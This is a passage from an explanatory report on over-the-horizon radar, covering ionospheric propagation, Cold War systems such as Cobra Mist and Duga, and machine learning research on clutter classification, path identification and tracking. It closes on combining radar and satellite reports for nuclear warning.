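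The same law produces a blind area close to the radar. At 15 MHz, with the critical frequency at 6 MHz, signals steeper than the limit pass through the layer, so none come down within about 1,375 km of the radar. Operators have to lower the frequency to reach closer targets. The Earth's curve limits a single bounce off a layer 300 km up to a range of about 3,800 km. Signals can bounce again and go farther, but they become weaker and less orderly each time.

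### What an echo reveals

At 15 MHz the wavelength λ is 20 m. How finely the radar can separate targets by distance depends on its bandwidth *B*, the width of the slice of spectrum it transmits on:

range resolution = *c* / 2*B*

where *c* is the speed of light. A bandwidth of 10 kHz separates targets 15 km apart. A conventional radar with a bandwidth of 1 MHz could separate targets 150 m apart, but the HF band is too crowded for that.

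Separating targets by direction requires a very large antenna. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's length, so a beam one degree wide needs an antenna more than a kilometre long. At a range of 1,500 km, that beam is 26 km across. The smallest area the radar can examine is therefore about 15 km by 26 km, and the land or sea inside it returns a far stronger echo than any aircraft.

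The radar can still find the aircraft because it is moving. A target closing at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by

Doppler shift = 2*v* / λ

An aircraft closing at 250 m/s shifts its echo by 25 Hz, while the clutter (unwanted echoes) from stationary ground stays near zero. The longer the receiver collects the echo, the smaller the shifts it can distinguish. Ten seconds is enough to separate shifts 0.1 Hz apart, or speeds 1 m/s apart. An aircraft flying across the beam has almost no closing speed, so its echo stays in the clutter.

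Ships are harder to detect. A ship approaching at 4 m/s, about 8 knots, shifts the frequency of its echo by only 0.4 Hz, which is where sea clutter peaks. The peak comes from waves spaced half a radar wavelength apart, 10 m in this case, whose echoes reinforce one another. In deep water, these waves travel at just under 4 m/s. A ship approaching at 20 knots produces a shift of about 1 Hz, which separates its echo from the peak.

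### How the ionosphere misleads the radar

The receiver measures how far the signal has travelled, and the software needs the height of the layer to convert this into a distance along the ground. In the flat-Earth example, the signal travels about 1,616 km to reach a target 1,500 km away. If the software assumes the layer is at 320 km when it is really at 300 km, it places the target about 16 km too close. For a target at distance *D* and a layer at height *h*, a small height error Δ*h* produces a distance error of about

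Δ*D* = 4*h*Δ*h* / *D*

Guo and colleagues name errors of this kind as a main source of inaccuracy in locating targets. Operators measure the layer's height with ionosondes, instruments that send a pulse up to the layer and time its return. But the height varies from place to place, and the signal may turn back toward the ground above an ocean or an adversary's territory, where nobody can install an ionosonde. Software then has to estimate the height there from measurements elsewhere.

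A signal can also take several paths at once, because it can reflect off either the E layer or the F layer on the way out and again on the way back. With the E layer at 110 km, one aircraft at 1,500 km would produce echoes at apparent distances of about 1,516, 1,566 and 1,616 km. The middle echo comes from the two mixed paths, which are equally long if the transmitter and receiver are close together. A radar with 15 km resolution would show the aircraft as three in a line. Software must combine these echoes to avoid exaggerating the size of a raid, but it may hide real aircraft if it combines echoes too readily.

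The ionosphere's layers also tilt and move. *The Enigma of the AN/FPS-95 OTH Radar* (Fowle, Key and colleagues, 1979) describes both effects at Cobra Mist, an Anglo-American OTHR on the English coast. Tilts could change a signal's apparent direction by several degrees, especially in the northern beams, and an error of one degree shifts a target's apparent position by 26 km at a distance of 1,500 km. Vertical movement shifted signals by 1 to 2 Hz. That is more than the Doppler shift of a slow ship, but clutter that takes the same path shifts with the signal, so software can use it to correct the error. Echoes also faded in and out, so an aircraft's echo often rose above the noise only when it was strongest.

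Auroras also return radar echoes. Because the charged regions move, these echoes spread over many Doppler shifts and can hide the echo from an aircraft. This happens even with line-of-sight radars. *Searching the Skies* (1997), a history of American defence radars, describes a 1950s prototype in Maine whose unexplained clutter turned out to be the northern lights. The problem is worse for an OTHR that has to look north, which matters for nuclear warning because the shortest routes between Russia and the United States cross the Arctic.

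Solar flares can disable the radar on the sunlit side of the Earth for an hour or more, because their X-rays add electrons to the lowest part of the ionosphere, which then absorbs HF signals. Magnetic storms can thin the F layer for days, which lowers the highest usable frequency. A high-altitude nuclear explosion also disrupts the ionosphere, so an OTHR would be less dependable once a nuclear war had begun.

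Interference from other transmitters is a more routine problem. At night Cobra Mist had to operate at 6 to 8 MHz, a range crowded with European shortwave stations, and its operators often struggled to find a clear channel 5 kHz wide. Sometimes they needed a frequency below 6 MHz, which the radar could not transmit, so they lost the nearer part of its coverage.

A radar shows no aircraft when its signal is escaping into space, just as it would if the sky were empty. Ground clutter helps operators tell the two cases apart because it confirms that the signal is reaching the area. If the clutter disappears, they know they cannot take an empty screen as evidence that no aircraft are there.

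### Cold War attempts to detect launches

In January 1964 NORAD asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff for a system that would detect missile launches directly. NORAD believed that Soviet missiles could fly over the Antarctic and hit North America before any existing radar detected them.

The American 440L system approached this problem by sending signals across the Soviet Union. *Over the Horizon Radar* (Emory and Williams, 2020), a local history of the 440L receiving site at Feltwell in England, lists four transmitters in Japan, Okinawa and the Philippines and five receivers in Europe. Feltwell began operating in March 1968. The transmitters ran continuously, and operators looked for disturbances that a missile might cause as it rose through a signal's path. A single disturbed signal could show only that something had happened along a route thousands of kilometres long, so a centre at Aviano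 in Italy compared data from the receivers.

Williams, a former Royal Air Force operator, recalls that 440L was hurried into service because it proved able to detect fractional orbital bombardment systems, weapons that enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. This is one person's memory after half a century, and it does not show how many launches the system missed or falsely reported. The system closed in 1975, after doubts about its reliability and press reports that it interfered with Japanese television. By then, infrared satellites were becoming a better way to detect launches.

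Cobra Mist collected echoes. The US Air Force had wanted to put it in Turkey, but no site was available there, so it went to Orford Ness in Suffolk. Its planners expected it to track aircraft over Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union and to detect missile launches from Plesetsk in northern Russia. It was the most powerful over-the-horizon radar of its time, but its beam was 7 degrees wide and its range resolution was 37 km at best, so each echo included reflections from an enormous area of ground.

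Fowle and colleagues, who all worked on the project, calculate that the ground echo in a typical case was about 35 million times as strong as an aircraft's. To detect aircraft reliably, the radar had to suppress clutter by a factor of at least 300 million, but it achieved a factor of between one and ten million. The remaining clutter appeared as noise at the same distances as the ground echoes, spread across the Doppler shifts where aircraft should have appeared. Even when operators knew an aircraft's flight plan, they tracked it less than half the time. Beams pointed at busy air routes near Moscow often showed few aircraft or none.

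The noise disappeared when engineers turned off the transmitters, so it depended on the radar's own signal. Tests ruled out the equipment, and signals sent one way between England and the eastern Mediterranean arrived without the noise, so the ionosphere was probably not the cause. The researchers then compared neighbouring beams around the Black Sea. In the two clearest comparisons, the beam over land received 87 and 82 percent of the two beams' combined noise, though ordinary clutter was about equally strong from land and sea. This suggested a source on land, perhaps vibrating fences, power lines or railway tracks, but the comparison used only about eight hours of data.

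Fowle's team also considered secret Soviet jamming. They calculated that 15 small stations could have produced the noise by repeating the radar's signal with altered frequencies, and that none would have needed much more than 2 watts. Nobody tested for jamming. Another OTHR recorded similar noise in 1973, which is some evidence against a jammer aimed at Cobra Mist, but the calculation still shows that an adversary might blind such a radar with small, low-power stations without anyone recognising the attack.

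A joint American and British scientific committee thought modifications could make the radar usable, with limits. The two governments decided against paying for the modifications and closed the radar on 30 June 1973, after the United States had spent between $100 million and $150 million. A later history column by IEEE AESS, an engineering society for aerospace and electronic systems, emphasises the primitive signal processing of the period and describes the receivers as "not especially good" at handling strong and weak signals together. That fits poorly with Fowle's account, in which engineers had tested the receivers and cleared them. Finer resolution would probably have helped whichever account is right, because a smaller patch of ground returns less clutter.

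The Soviet Duga radars, one near Chernobyl and one in eastern Siberia, operated between 1976 and 1989 and transmitted at more than 10 MW. Their tapping noise on shortwave radio earned them the nickname "Russian Woodpecker". The American missile fields are about 8,000 km from Chernobyl, so the signal needed two or three bounces each way and had to cross the disturbed Arctic ionosphere. By most accounts, Duga never became a dependable way of detecting a missile attack.

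### Earlier notice of bombers and cruise missiles

The next American system, OTH-B, had the easier task of watching the air approaches to the United States. According to Air Combat Command's *Over the Horizon Backscatter Radar*, the US Air Force developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to cover all altitudes out to 1,800 nautical miles (about 3,300 km). The Air Force built the east-coast and west-coast radars but wound them down after the Cold War. Cruise missiles were already a concern in 1987, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Steady Steps in Strategic C3I* reported plans for about forty test flights in which drones would imitate Soviet cruise missiles approaching the radar in Maine.

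Long radar range gives far more extra warning time against aircraft than against ballistic missiles. A bomber flying at 250 m/s takes three hours and twenty minutes to cover 3,000 km. *Searching the Skies* gives a range of about 350 km for the main long-range radar of the North Warning System, the radar chain across Alaska and northern Canada. The same bomber would cross that distance in about 24 minutes. A cruise missile flying at an altitude of 100 m comes over a ground radar's horizon about 40 km away, less than three minutes before it reaches the radar.

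*Deterring Arctic Threats* (Lee and Poling, 2023) describes how an OTHR would work with other sensors. Intelligence or patrol aircraft might first notice suspicious activity, such as a bomber leaving an Arctic base where a ship had delivered cruise missiles the week before. The OTHR would then track the bomber and pass its location to aircraft and conventional radars, which would confirm what it was and how many aircraft were with it. The US Air Force was planning four new OTHRs for this purpose. Lee and Poling give their range as up to 4,000 nautical miles. That is about twice what a single bounce allows, so coverage at that distance would probably be much less reliable.

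Detecting a bomber before it fires provides strategic warning, even though the warning comes from a sensor. Leaders could use the extra hours to send up fighters or contact the other government. But an OTHR cannot tell whether an aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons, and Russian bombers routinely patrol near American airspace. Once a cruise missile is in flight, the heat from its small engine may be too faint for satellites designed to detect large rockets. There may then be no infrared report to confirm the radar's, as dual phenomenology requires.

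Cruise missiles are also difficult targets for OTHR. A 6 m missile is much shorter than the 20 m wavelength of a 15 MHz signal, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the wavelength. If operators have to drop to 8 MHz at night, the echo becomes roughly twelve times weaker. Echoes from bombers weaken less because bombers are closer in size to the wavelength. An attacker could therefore choose the hour when the radar was least likely to detect its missiles.

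### Ballistic missiles and satellites

HF radar can detect a ballistic missile in a test. In the 1960s, researchers with Madre, the US Navy's experimental OTHR in Maryland, reported detecting missiles soon after launch from Cape Canaveral. In 1967, American researchers observed ten launches of a short-range interceptor in New Mexico and found signals that seemed related to the launch in eight of them. But they knew when and where to look, which makes detection much easier than it would be in a surprise attack.

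A missile's acceleration makes its echo hard to pick out. At a wavelength of 20 m, a missile accelerating towards the radar at 30 m/s² changes its Doppler shift by 3 Hz every second. Over ten seconds, the echo spreads across about 300 of the 0.1 Hz steps that the receiver could otherwise distinguish. Software can undo this spreading by trying many possible accelerations and keeping the one that gives the strongest signal.

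Hennessy, Yardley and colleagues (2025), in *Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar*, use this method to track satellites with an experimental Australian radar. The radar works at around 30 MHz, high enough for the signal to pass through the ionosphere, so it detects targets directly instead of by bouncing the signal off the ionosphere. Modern graphics processors let the radar test hundreds of possible accelerations in real time while covering a sector 90 degrees wide. Colbert, in *An Analysis of the Potential for Using Over-the-Horizon Radar Systems*, earlier proposed using Australia's existing OTHR network to watch space, but warned that the network would locate objects poorly.

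The Australian results support that warning. Correcting for the ionosphere reduced the average range error from 5 km to 1 km, in a quiet part of the solar cycle when the ionosphere's effect is relatively small. After three minutes of tracking one satellite, the average errors were still 17 km in position and 27 m/s in velocity. Across an hour of observations, the median errors for known satellites tracked for more than a minute were 28 km and 182 m/s. Speed errors of 27 to 182 m/s would move an intercontinental missile's predicted impact by roughly 160 to 1,100 km. Combining two passes of a rocket body, a day apart, reduced the errors to 9 km and 19 m/s, but this method can't be used on a missile because it makes only one pass.

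The size of the target also limits detection. Hennessy and colleagues expect HF radar to detect large satellites but not very small ones or minor debris, and a separated warhead a couple of metres long would also be much shorter than the radar's wavelength. The radar would have a better chance of detecting the whole missile while its engines were burning, and could then direct a more precise sensor towards it. In the Australian trials, the radar guided a telescope to an uncatalogued satellite in the middle of a pass, and the telescope followed it for another 158 seconds.

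## Machine learning in over-the-horizon radar

An OTHR depends on its software more than a line-of-sight radar does, because the software has to work out what the ionosphere did to each signal. Researchers have tried machine learning on several parts of this task. The best-measured gains are in telling land clutter from sea clutter, which helps to place targets on a map. There is much less evidence that machine learning helps sky-wave radars find more aircraft or missiles. Little of the research on machine learning in radar has dealt with OTHR. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 600 papers under topics such as recognising other transmitters, interpreting radar images and resisting jamming, but had no section for OTHR.

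### Choosing a frequency and forecasting the ionosphere

The radar needs a frequency that the ionosphere will return to the area its operators want to watch. They usually start from an ionogram, which plots an ionosonde's echoes across a range of frequencies. Echoes from an ionospheric layer stop at its critical frequency, from which the secant law gives the highest usable frequency for a given distance. Radio planners commonly stay about 15 percent below that limit in case the layer weakens. With a limit of 16 MHz, they would aim for about 13.6 MHz and look for a clear channel nearby.

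Ionograms are hard for a computer to read. The Earth's magnetic field splits each pulse in two, and each part leaves its own trace. A dense patch at 100 km can reflect a pulse several times, which adds traces at apparent heights of 200 and 300 km. *Physically-Informed Fuzzy Clustering of Vertical Sounding Ionograms* (2026) notes that traces can touch or cross, so software can't just read off one height for each frequency. Its method removes noise and groups the remaining points into traces, using a kind of clustering that needs no labelled examples. Other researchers use neural networks. *Do Ionogram Images Improve Short-Term Forecasts of Post-Sunset Equatorial GNSS Scintillation?* (2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues on forecasting the shape of ionograms an hour ahead. Such forecasts could let operators lower the frequency before they lose coverage at nightfall.

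An ionogram describes the ionosphere above one site. For other places, engineers traditionally use models of average conditions at a given hour, season and level of solar activity. *Forecasting the Ionosphere from Sparse GNSS Data with Temporal-Fusion Transformers* (2025) instead trains a network on solar and magnetic measurements and on electron counts derived from navigation satellites. In tests on data from 2010 to 2025, the network forecast the electron count up to 24 hours ahead, with typical errors as low as 3.33 × 10¹⁶ electrons above each square metre of ground.

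The effect of that error on a radar can be roughly estimated, because the critical frequency rises with the square root of the layer's peak electron density. If the count one afternoon is 30 units and the layer keeps its usual shape, an error of 3.33 units is 11 percent in density and about 5.5 percent in critical frequency, which moves a 16 MHz limit by roughly 0.9 MHz. That is well within the planners' 15 percent margin. However, the count includes electrons above the layer's peak, which don't affect a signal that turns back below them, and it does not give the layer's height. *Forecasting Local Ionospheric Parameters Using Transformers* (2025) uses a similar type of network for local properties of the ionosphere, which are closer to what a radar needs.

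These studies all concern the information used to choose a frequency. None measured whether a radar using learned forecasts would choose better frequencies or lose fewer targets.

### Identifying an echo's path

An echo may have bounced off the ionosphere once or several times, or it may have come from the ionosphere without reaching the ground. Mistaking one path for another can put a target in the wrong place. On the flat-Earth figures used earlier, with a layer at 300 km, a signal that reaches a target 3,000 km away in two bounces travels about 3,232 km each way. Software that assumed a single bounce would place the target about 175 km too far away.

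Research radars usually separate ground echoes from ionospheric ones with a simple rule based on each echo's Doppler shift and frequency spread. Berngardt and Lavygin (2025), in *Self-learning signal classifier for decameter coherent scatter radars*, built a neural network that distinguishes many more kinds of echo. They used data from 12 radars that study the ionosphere at 8 to 20 MHz. For each radar, they took one year of low solar activity and one year of high, for a total of about 24 million unlabeled echoes.

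Their software traced each signal's probable path through a standard model of the ionosphere. A clustering program then grouped similar echoes within each recording session, and the network learned a single set of classes that fitted the groupings from all the sessions. The final network had only 2,669 parameters and 37 classes, 12 of which almost never occurred.

To find out which classes were dependable, Berngardt and Lavygin compared networks trained on quiet-Sun years, active-Sun years and both. Fourteen classes had clear counterparts across the networks. The researchers could physically explain ten classes, including ground echoes that had taken one, two and three bounces. An OTHR needs to tell these echoes apart to avoid the 175 km error.

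The network's accuracy is hard to judge because nobody knew the true path of each echo. It scored about 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that score measures how well it reproduced the clustering program's groups. Comparing networks with one another is a harder test, and the results were mixed. Any two networks agreed at least 91 percent of the time on whether a pair of echoes belonged together, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. On a measure that corrects for chance, the lowest score was about 35 percent.

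The most useful inputs were the height at which the signal scattered and the shape of the second half of its path. Both come from simulation, so Berngardt and Lavygin expect significant errors where the model of the ionosphere is poor or the radar can't reliably measure the vertical angle of the returning signal. Errors in a conventional model can therefore cause errors in a learned classifier that uses its output.

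### Separating targets from clutter

An OTHR conventionally detects targets by their Doppler shift, using an adaptive threshold that compares each echo with its surroundings. A neural network can learn subtler differences between targets and clutter, but it first needs labelled examples of each. Labelling is difficult because radar echoes don't look like anything recognisable, and even specialists can mislabel a faint one.

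In *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much such mistakes matter. They used real echoes from two short-range microwave radars, one watching a steel buoy off the Chinese coast and the other watching drones. They deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, then tested the networks on correctly labelled data. In the buoy test, they counted how many targets each network detected at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tests. Networks trained the ordinary way did markedly worse as the share of wrong labels rose, while those trained with the team's own method performed well until nearly half the labels were wrong.

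The method changes the penalty that the network receives for a wrong answer. Suppose there are two possible labels, target and clutter, and the penalties for a given answer under the two labels always add up to a constant *C*. Let *L* be the penalty under the correct label. If a fraction φ of the labels are wrong at random, the average penalty is

(1 − φ)*L* + φ(*C* − *L*) = (1 − 2φ)*L* + φ*C*

The last term does not depend on the network's output. As long as φ is below 0.5, the first term still rewards correct outputs, but more weakly. With enough data, training on the faulty labels therefore leads to the same best network as training on correct labels.

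This could help with OTHR, where reliable labels are scarce, but the proof assumes that every example is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. That might not be true of the faintest aircraft. If Cobra Mist's operators had labelled training data from what they could see, they would have marked many real aircraft as clutter, and a network could have learned to ignore the targets that operators most needed better software to detect.

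Faint echoes are also a problem in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), which compares a network with a conventional filter and adaptive threshold, again not on an OTHR. With its original training set, the network did worse than the conventional method. After the researchers added empty scenes, distorted signals and other difficult examples to the training set, it did clearly better overall, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 tests. But the conventional method still detected more of the weakest echoes, so the overall improvement might not help a radar whose targets are nearly always weak.

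These false-alarm rates would also be high for an OTHR. If a radar divides its area into 5,000 cells and checks 200 Doppler steps in each, it makes a million tests per scan. One false alarm per 10,000 tests would produce 100 false detections per scan, which the tracking software would have to remove.

Other experiments use high-frequency surface-wave radars, whose signals follow the sea surface out to about 200 nautical miles (370 km). *Sea Clutter Suppression Method of HFSWR Based on RBF Neural Network Model* uses a neural network to suppress sea clutter. *Stacked Autoencoders for Outlier Detection in Over-the-Horizon Radar Signals* detects unusual signals with networks that compress each signal and then rebuild it, because unusual signals should be harder to rebuild. Surface-wave radars use the same HF band as sky-wave radars and also face sea clutter, but their signals don't have to bounce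 off the moving ionosphere to reach the target, so these experiments don't test the methods against the main difficulty of sky-wave radar.

### Linking echoes into tracks

One aircraft can produce several echoes per scan, so the tracker has to determine which echoes came from the same aircraft and which path each one took. *Measurement-Level Fusion for OTHR Network Using Message Passing* (2020) warns that wrong matches create ghost tracks, which look like extra aircraft.

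Guo's team built a tracker for this problem that uses statistics and an explicit model of the ionosphere instead of a neural network, so it can serve as a baseline for learned trackers. They simulated five aircraft, each with four possible signal paths and a 70 percent chance of detection on each path. On average, that gives 14 real echoes per scan, mixed with 50 false ones. Multiple paths make it harder to match echoes to aircraft, but they also make it less likely that the radar will lose an aircraft entirely. If the paths fade independently, the chance of losing an aircraft on all four at once is only 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent.

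The tracker divides each layer into 144 patches and assumes that neighbouring patches have similar heights. It alternates between estimating the aircraft's positions, given the heights, and the heights, given the positions. Guo's team ran each test 400 times. The table shows the average error in range for one of the aircraft.

| Information about layer heights | Average range error |
|---|---|
| Fixed average heights | 1.97 km |
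| Measurements from two ionosondes | 1.44 km |
| Ionosondes and the radar's own echoes | 1.30 km |

Most of the improvement came from the ionosondes. The radar's own echoes were more useful when the software tracked all five aircraft together, because each aircraft provided information about a different part of the ionosphere. The average error in the F layer's height was 9.3 km with ionosondes alone, 7.2 km when the software also tracked each aircraft separately, and 5.1 km when it tracked them together.

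Using 30 scans at once instead of one reduced the range error to about 1 km, but at 20 seconds a scan, 30 scans take ten minutes to collect. A bomber flying at 250 m/s covers 150 km in that time, so the longer window is better suited to reconstructing a track than to raising an alarm.

The simulation also made tracking easier than it would be in practice. Guo's team generated the layer heights from the same statistical model that the tracker assumed, and gave the tracker the correct average heights. They drew new heights for every scan, so errors in opposite directions tended to cancel out. A real layer can stay 20 km lower than expected for an hour, which would shift every estimated position in the same direction. Errors with a real radar would probably be larger than 1.3 km.

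Researchers still work on statistical methods in this area. *Joint Target Detection and Tracking in Multipath Environment* (2016) tests one such method in simulation. *On the Convergence of Belief Propagation for Multipath Data Association* (2026) studies software that repeatedly updates the probability of each match between an echo, an aircraft and a path. The paper proves that the updates converge instead of cycling forever, and checks this in a simulated OTHR scenario. Such a guarantee is valuable in a warning system and hard to obtain for a neural network.

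Machine learning could still supply part of a statistical tracker. Guo and colleagues left it to future work to learn the pattern of ionospheric layer heights from past measurements. Such a tracker would continue to model the signal paths explicitly, and engineers could check the learned heights against ionosonde measurements.

### Converting radar coordinates into map positions

Known landmarks can help to correct the radar's map. Suppose the boundary between land and sea clutter appears at a distance of 1,616 km along the signal's path, and a map shows that the coast is 1,500 km away. In the flat-Earth example, the layer's height must be

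*h* = √(808² − 750²) ≈ 300 km

The software can then use that height to locate aircraft near the same stretch of coast. To do this, it has to recognise which radar cells contain land and which contain sea.

Sea and land clutter have different Doppler patterns. Waves moving towards and away from the radar give sea clutter two peaks, one on each side of zero, while stationary land gives a single peak near zero. A radar cell on the coast shows all three peaks. An engineer can write a rule to tell these patterns apart, and *Data Augmentation and Classification of Sea-Land Clutter* (2023) describes an earlier method by Turley and colleagues based on a ratio of signal energies. But noise and ionospheric motion can blur the peaks, so machine learning might help somewhat.

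In *A Sea-Land Clutter Classification Framework for Over-the-Horizon-Radar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested clutter classification on 3,000 real samples from a sky-wave radar, divided equally between sea, land and coast. Samples were easy to collect, but labelling them took specialist knowledge, so the team trained two networks against each other. One generated imitation clutter, and the other learned to detect the imitations and classify the labelled samples. By detecting imitations, the second network learned the structure of real clutter without more labels.

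With 90 labelled samples and many unlabelled ones, the network classified 96.0 percent of test samples correctly. Ordinary training on 90 labelled samples alone gave 83.1 percent. Four older machine-learning methods scored between 94.2 and 95.8 percent, but they used all 2,100 labels in the training set. The network reached 98.9 percent with 1,200 labels. The main benefit was saving specialists' time, since the older methods were already fairly accurate with enough labels.

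Accuracy fell when the radar's settings changed. Zhang, Pan and García (2024), in *Multisource Semisupervised Adversarial Domain Generalization Network for Cross-Scene Sea-Land Clutter Classification*, used real clutter collected over 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pulses. More pulses make the Doppler peaks sharper. A plain network trained at one setting and tested at another averaged 80.4 percent accuracy. Its worst result was 68.1 percent, when it was trained at 128 pulses and tested at 1,024.

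The researchers then built a network that was also trained on unlabelled clutter from two other settings, though never on data from the setting used in the test. It averaged 92.1 percent and scored 89.3 percent in the case where the plain network had done worst. This is good evidence that varied training data help, even without labels. But the test varied only the number of pulses, which the operators choose and which is always available to the software. A radar could keep a separate classifier for each of these settings, but not for every state of the ionosphere.

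Both studies measure the percentage of samples classified correctly, not the error in an aircraft's position. The two are only loosely related, because the effect of a misclassification depends on where it falls. A single "land" cell in the middle of the ocean is easy to discard, but a run of errors along one stretch of coast could shift the whole map. Such a run could occur if signals reached the land by two paths through ionospheric layers moving at different speeds, because the land would then show two Doppler peaks, as the sea does.

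### Why the results may not carry over

An experiment needs correct answers to compare with the software's output. The source of those answers limits what each study can establish.

| Work | Radar | Data | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berngardt and Lavygin | HF research radars | Real | Groups found by clustering software |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Sky-wave OTHR | Real | Labels for sea, land and coast |
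| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Sky-wave OTHR | Real | Labels for sea, land and coast |
| Guo and colleagues | Sky-wave OTHR | Simulated | The simulation |
| Zang and colleagues | Microwave radars | Real | Known targets, with some training labels changed |

None of these studies tests a learned detector on real aircraft or missiles seen by a sky-wave radar. Airliners and merchant ships broadcast their positions, which OTHR operators could use to label many echoes with little effort. Bombers and cruise missiles on an attack would not broadcast, and they might differ from airliners in size, speed and route. A detector trained mostly on airliners could perform well in daily use and still miss the targets that matter for nuclear warning. Test flights would help, but operators could fly only a limited number at each hour of the day and in each season.

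The ionosphere changes with the time of day, the season and solar activity, which makes this shortage worse. A year's recordings can contain millions of echoes and still cover only part of the roughly 11-year solar cycle. Berngardt and Lavygin found that their network needed 56 units in its inner layer to separate echoes in data from years when the Sun was active, compared with 46 for quiet years, which suggests that the active years were more complicated. Software developed when the Sun was quiet might begin to fail several years later, even if the radar and code stay the same.

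The way researchers divide their data can hide this problem. If they split a collection at random, samples from the same afternoon may end up in both the training set and the test set, so the network is tested on ionospheric conditions it was trained on. Researchers could test it more rigorously by holding back a whole season, or all the years of high solar activity, and reporting the results for each separately. The test data should also include magnetic storms, since an average over mostly calm days could hide a complete failure on a few disturbed ones.

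Besides hiding aircraft, auroral echoes at high latitudes can blur the peaks that distinguish land from sea. In Berngardt and Lavygin's data, the radars at McMurdo and the South Pole recorded mainly seven classes of echo and no ground echoes. The researchers attribute the lack of ground echoes to the surrounding ice, which doesn't scatter the signal back towards the radar.

If Arctic ice behaves in the same way, winter could make it harder for a northern OTHR to match coastlines with a map and for its operators to tell an empty sky from a signal that failed to arrive. The effect may well be smaller in the north, because much of the Arctic's broken sea ice is rougher than the Antarctic ice sheet. Engineers would have to measure the effect there, because results from a classifier trained on warm coasts give little indication of how it would perform over ice.

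### What current programmes disclose about AI

Interest in OTHR has revived. *HF Radar Signatures and Their Use for Target Classification, Recognition and Identification* attributes this mainly to faster weapons with longer ranges. Public information gives much stronger evidence of research interest in AI for the new radars than of its operational use.

Canada has the best-documented new over-the-horizon radar programme. On 22 June 2026 it signed an agreement to acquire Australian technology for an Arctic radar, according to National Defence's *Canada–Australia Partnership on Arctic Over-the-Horizon Radar* (2026). BAE Systems Australia will deliver the radar, and Canada expects a first operational capability by December 2029. The Canadian Press' *Canada, Australia formalize deal for Arctic over-the-horizon radar system* (2026) puts Canada's commitment at more than C$6 billion.

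The department's description of the radar mentions long-range detection and tracking, better awareness of northern airspace and more time for decisions, but not AI. It stresses that the Australian technology is "proven", which suggests that Canada is relying on established methods for the first version, though these could include some machine learning. The agreements also cover sharing information, technology and intellectual property, which could matter later because Canada would have no recordings of its own from the new radar when the radar began operating.

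Australian recordings would be only a partial substitute, because Australia's Jindalee network looks mainly north towards the tropics, where there is no aurora, while Canada's radar will look into the auroral zone. The Canadian radar's first few years would also provide little experience of an active Sun, since solar activity was near its peak in 2024 and should be near its next minimum around 2030. National Defence presents the purchase as a way to reduce technical risk, which is reasonable for the antennas, transmitters and basic processing, but would be less true of any software trained on Australian data.

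China's published research shows serious interest in machine learning for sky-wave radar. China's national science foundation funded the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, which used real OTHR data. Kun Lu, a co-author of both that study and Guo's tracker paper, worked at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, a leading developer of Chinese military radars. University researchers in this field therefore work with people who could put their methods into service. But the papers report experiments on stored or simulated data and do not show that any Chinese radar uses the software in operation.

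The EU-funded iFURTHER project also counts as research interest. Its full name refers to a "cognitive network" of high-frequency sensors. Radar engineers use "cognitive" for equipment that adjusts its transmissions in response to what it receives, which could suit an OTHR that has to keep changing frequency. Such a system might use machine learning or follow written rules, so the name alone does not show whether iFURTHER uses machine learning.

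The studies described here provide no evidence on whether Jindalee, the planned American homeland radars or Russia's Container radar use machine learning, and the lack of evidence in academic papers is no reason to assume that they don't. A statement that a radar "uses AI" could refer to anything from reading ionograms to deciding which echoes an operator sees, so a useful disclosure would name the software's task and give its miss and false-alarm rates under different ionospheric conditions.

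## Combining sensor reports into one warning

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. For nuclear warning, the reports come from infrared satellites, line-of-sight radars and, for bombers and cruise missiles, over-the-horizon radars. Two reports that are weak on their own can together be strong evidence of an attack, but only if the sensors are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. AI can make the combined warning faster and more sensitive, but also make shared mistakes more likely.

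### From separate reports to one track

The software first converts the radar and satellite reports to a common time and set of coordinates. If a missile is coasting at 7 km per second, a report stamped two seconds late puts it 14 km out of place. The software uses the missile's estimated speed and direction to calculate where each report would place it at the same moment. For infrared satellites, converting the coordinates works best when two of them view the missile from different angles. Hayes notes that for regional missile warning, Strategic Command gives its infrared satellites a green rating only where they have this "stereo" view of the whole area. Stereo coverage gives a better position but is not dual phenomenology, because both satellites detect heat.

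Next, the software decides which reports concern the same object. Some are copies. The American network sends sensor messages over two routes, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software at the receiving centre has to delete the slower copy. Operators can also create duplicates by reporting one missile under two track numbers. Strategic Command calls this a "double release", and the regional site responsible must immediately cancel one of the messages. A missed duplicate can make one missile look like two, or one sensor's report look like agreement between two sensors.

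For reports from different sensors, a standard test compares the gap between the reported positions with the errors that the sensors normally make:

*d* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the positions and σ₁ and σ₂ the typical errors. Suppose a satellite and a radar report positions 12 km apart, with typical errors of 4 km and 3 km. The combined error is 5 km, so *d* is 2.4, and a tracker with a limit of 3 would treat the reports as one missile. If each sensor's error were only 1 km, *d* would be about 8.5 and the tracker would count two missiles. In a mass launch many different pairings can pass this test. Twenty satellite tracks and twenty radar tracks can pair off in more than two billion billion ways, so the software has to find a plausible set without checking them all. A learned model could bring in other clues, such as whether the engine burn recorded by the satellite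 fits the speed measured by the radar.

The software then merges the matched reports and gives more weight to the more precise sensor:

*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the two sensors have errors of 4 km and 3 km, the merged position has a typical error of 2.4 km, lower than either sensor's alone. But the formula holds only if the two errors are unrelated. If both reports were copies of the radar's report, the software would calculate an error of 2.1 km when the true figure was still 3 km.

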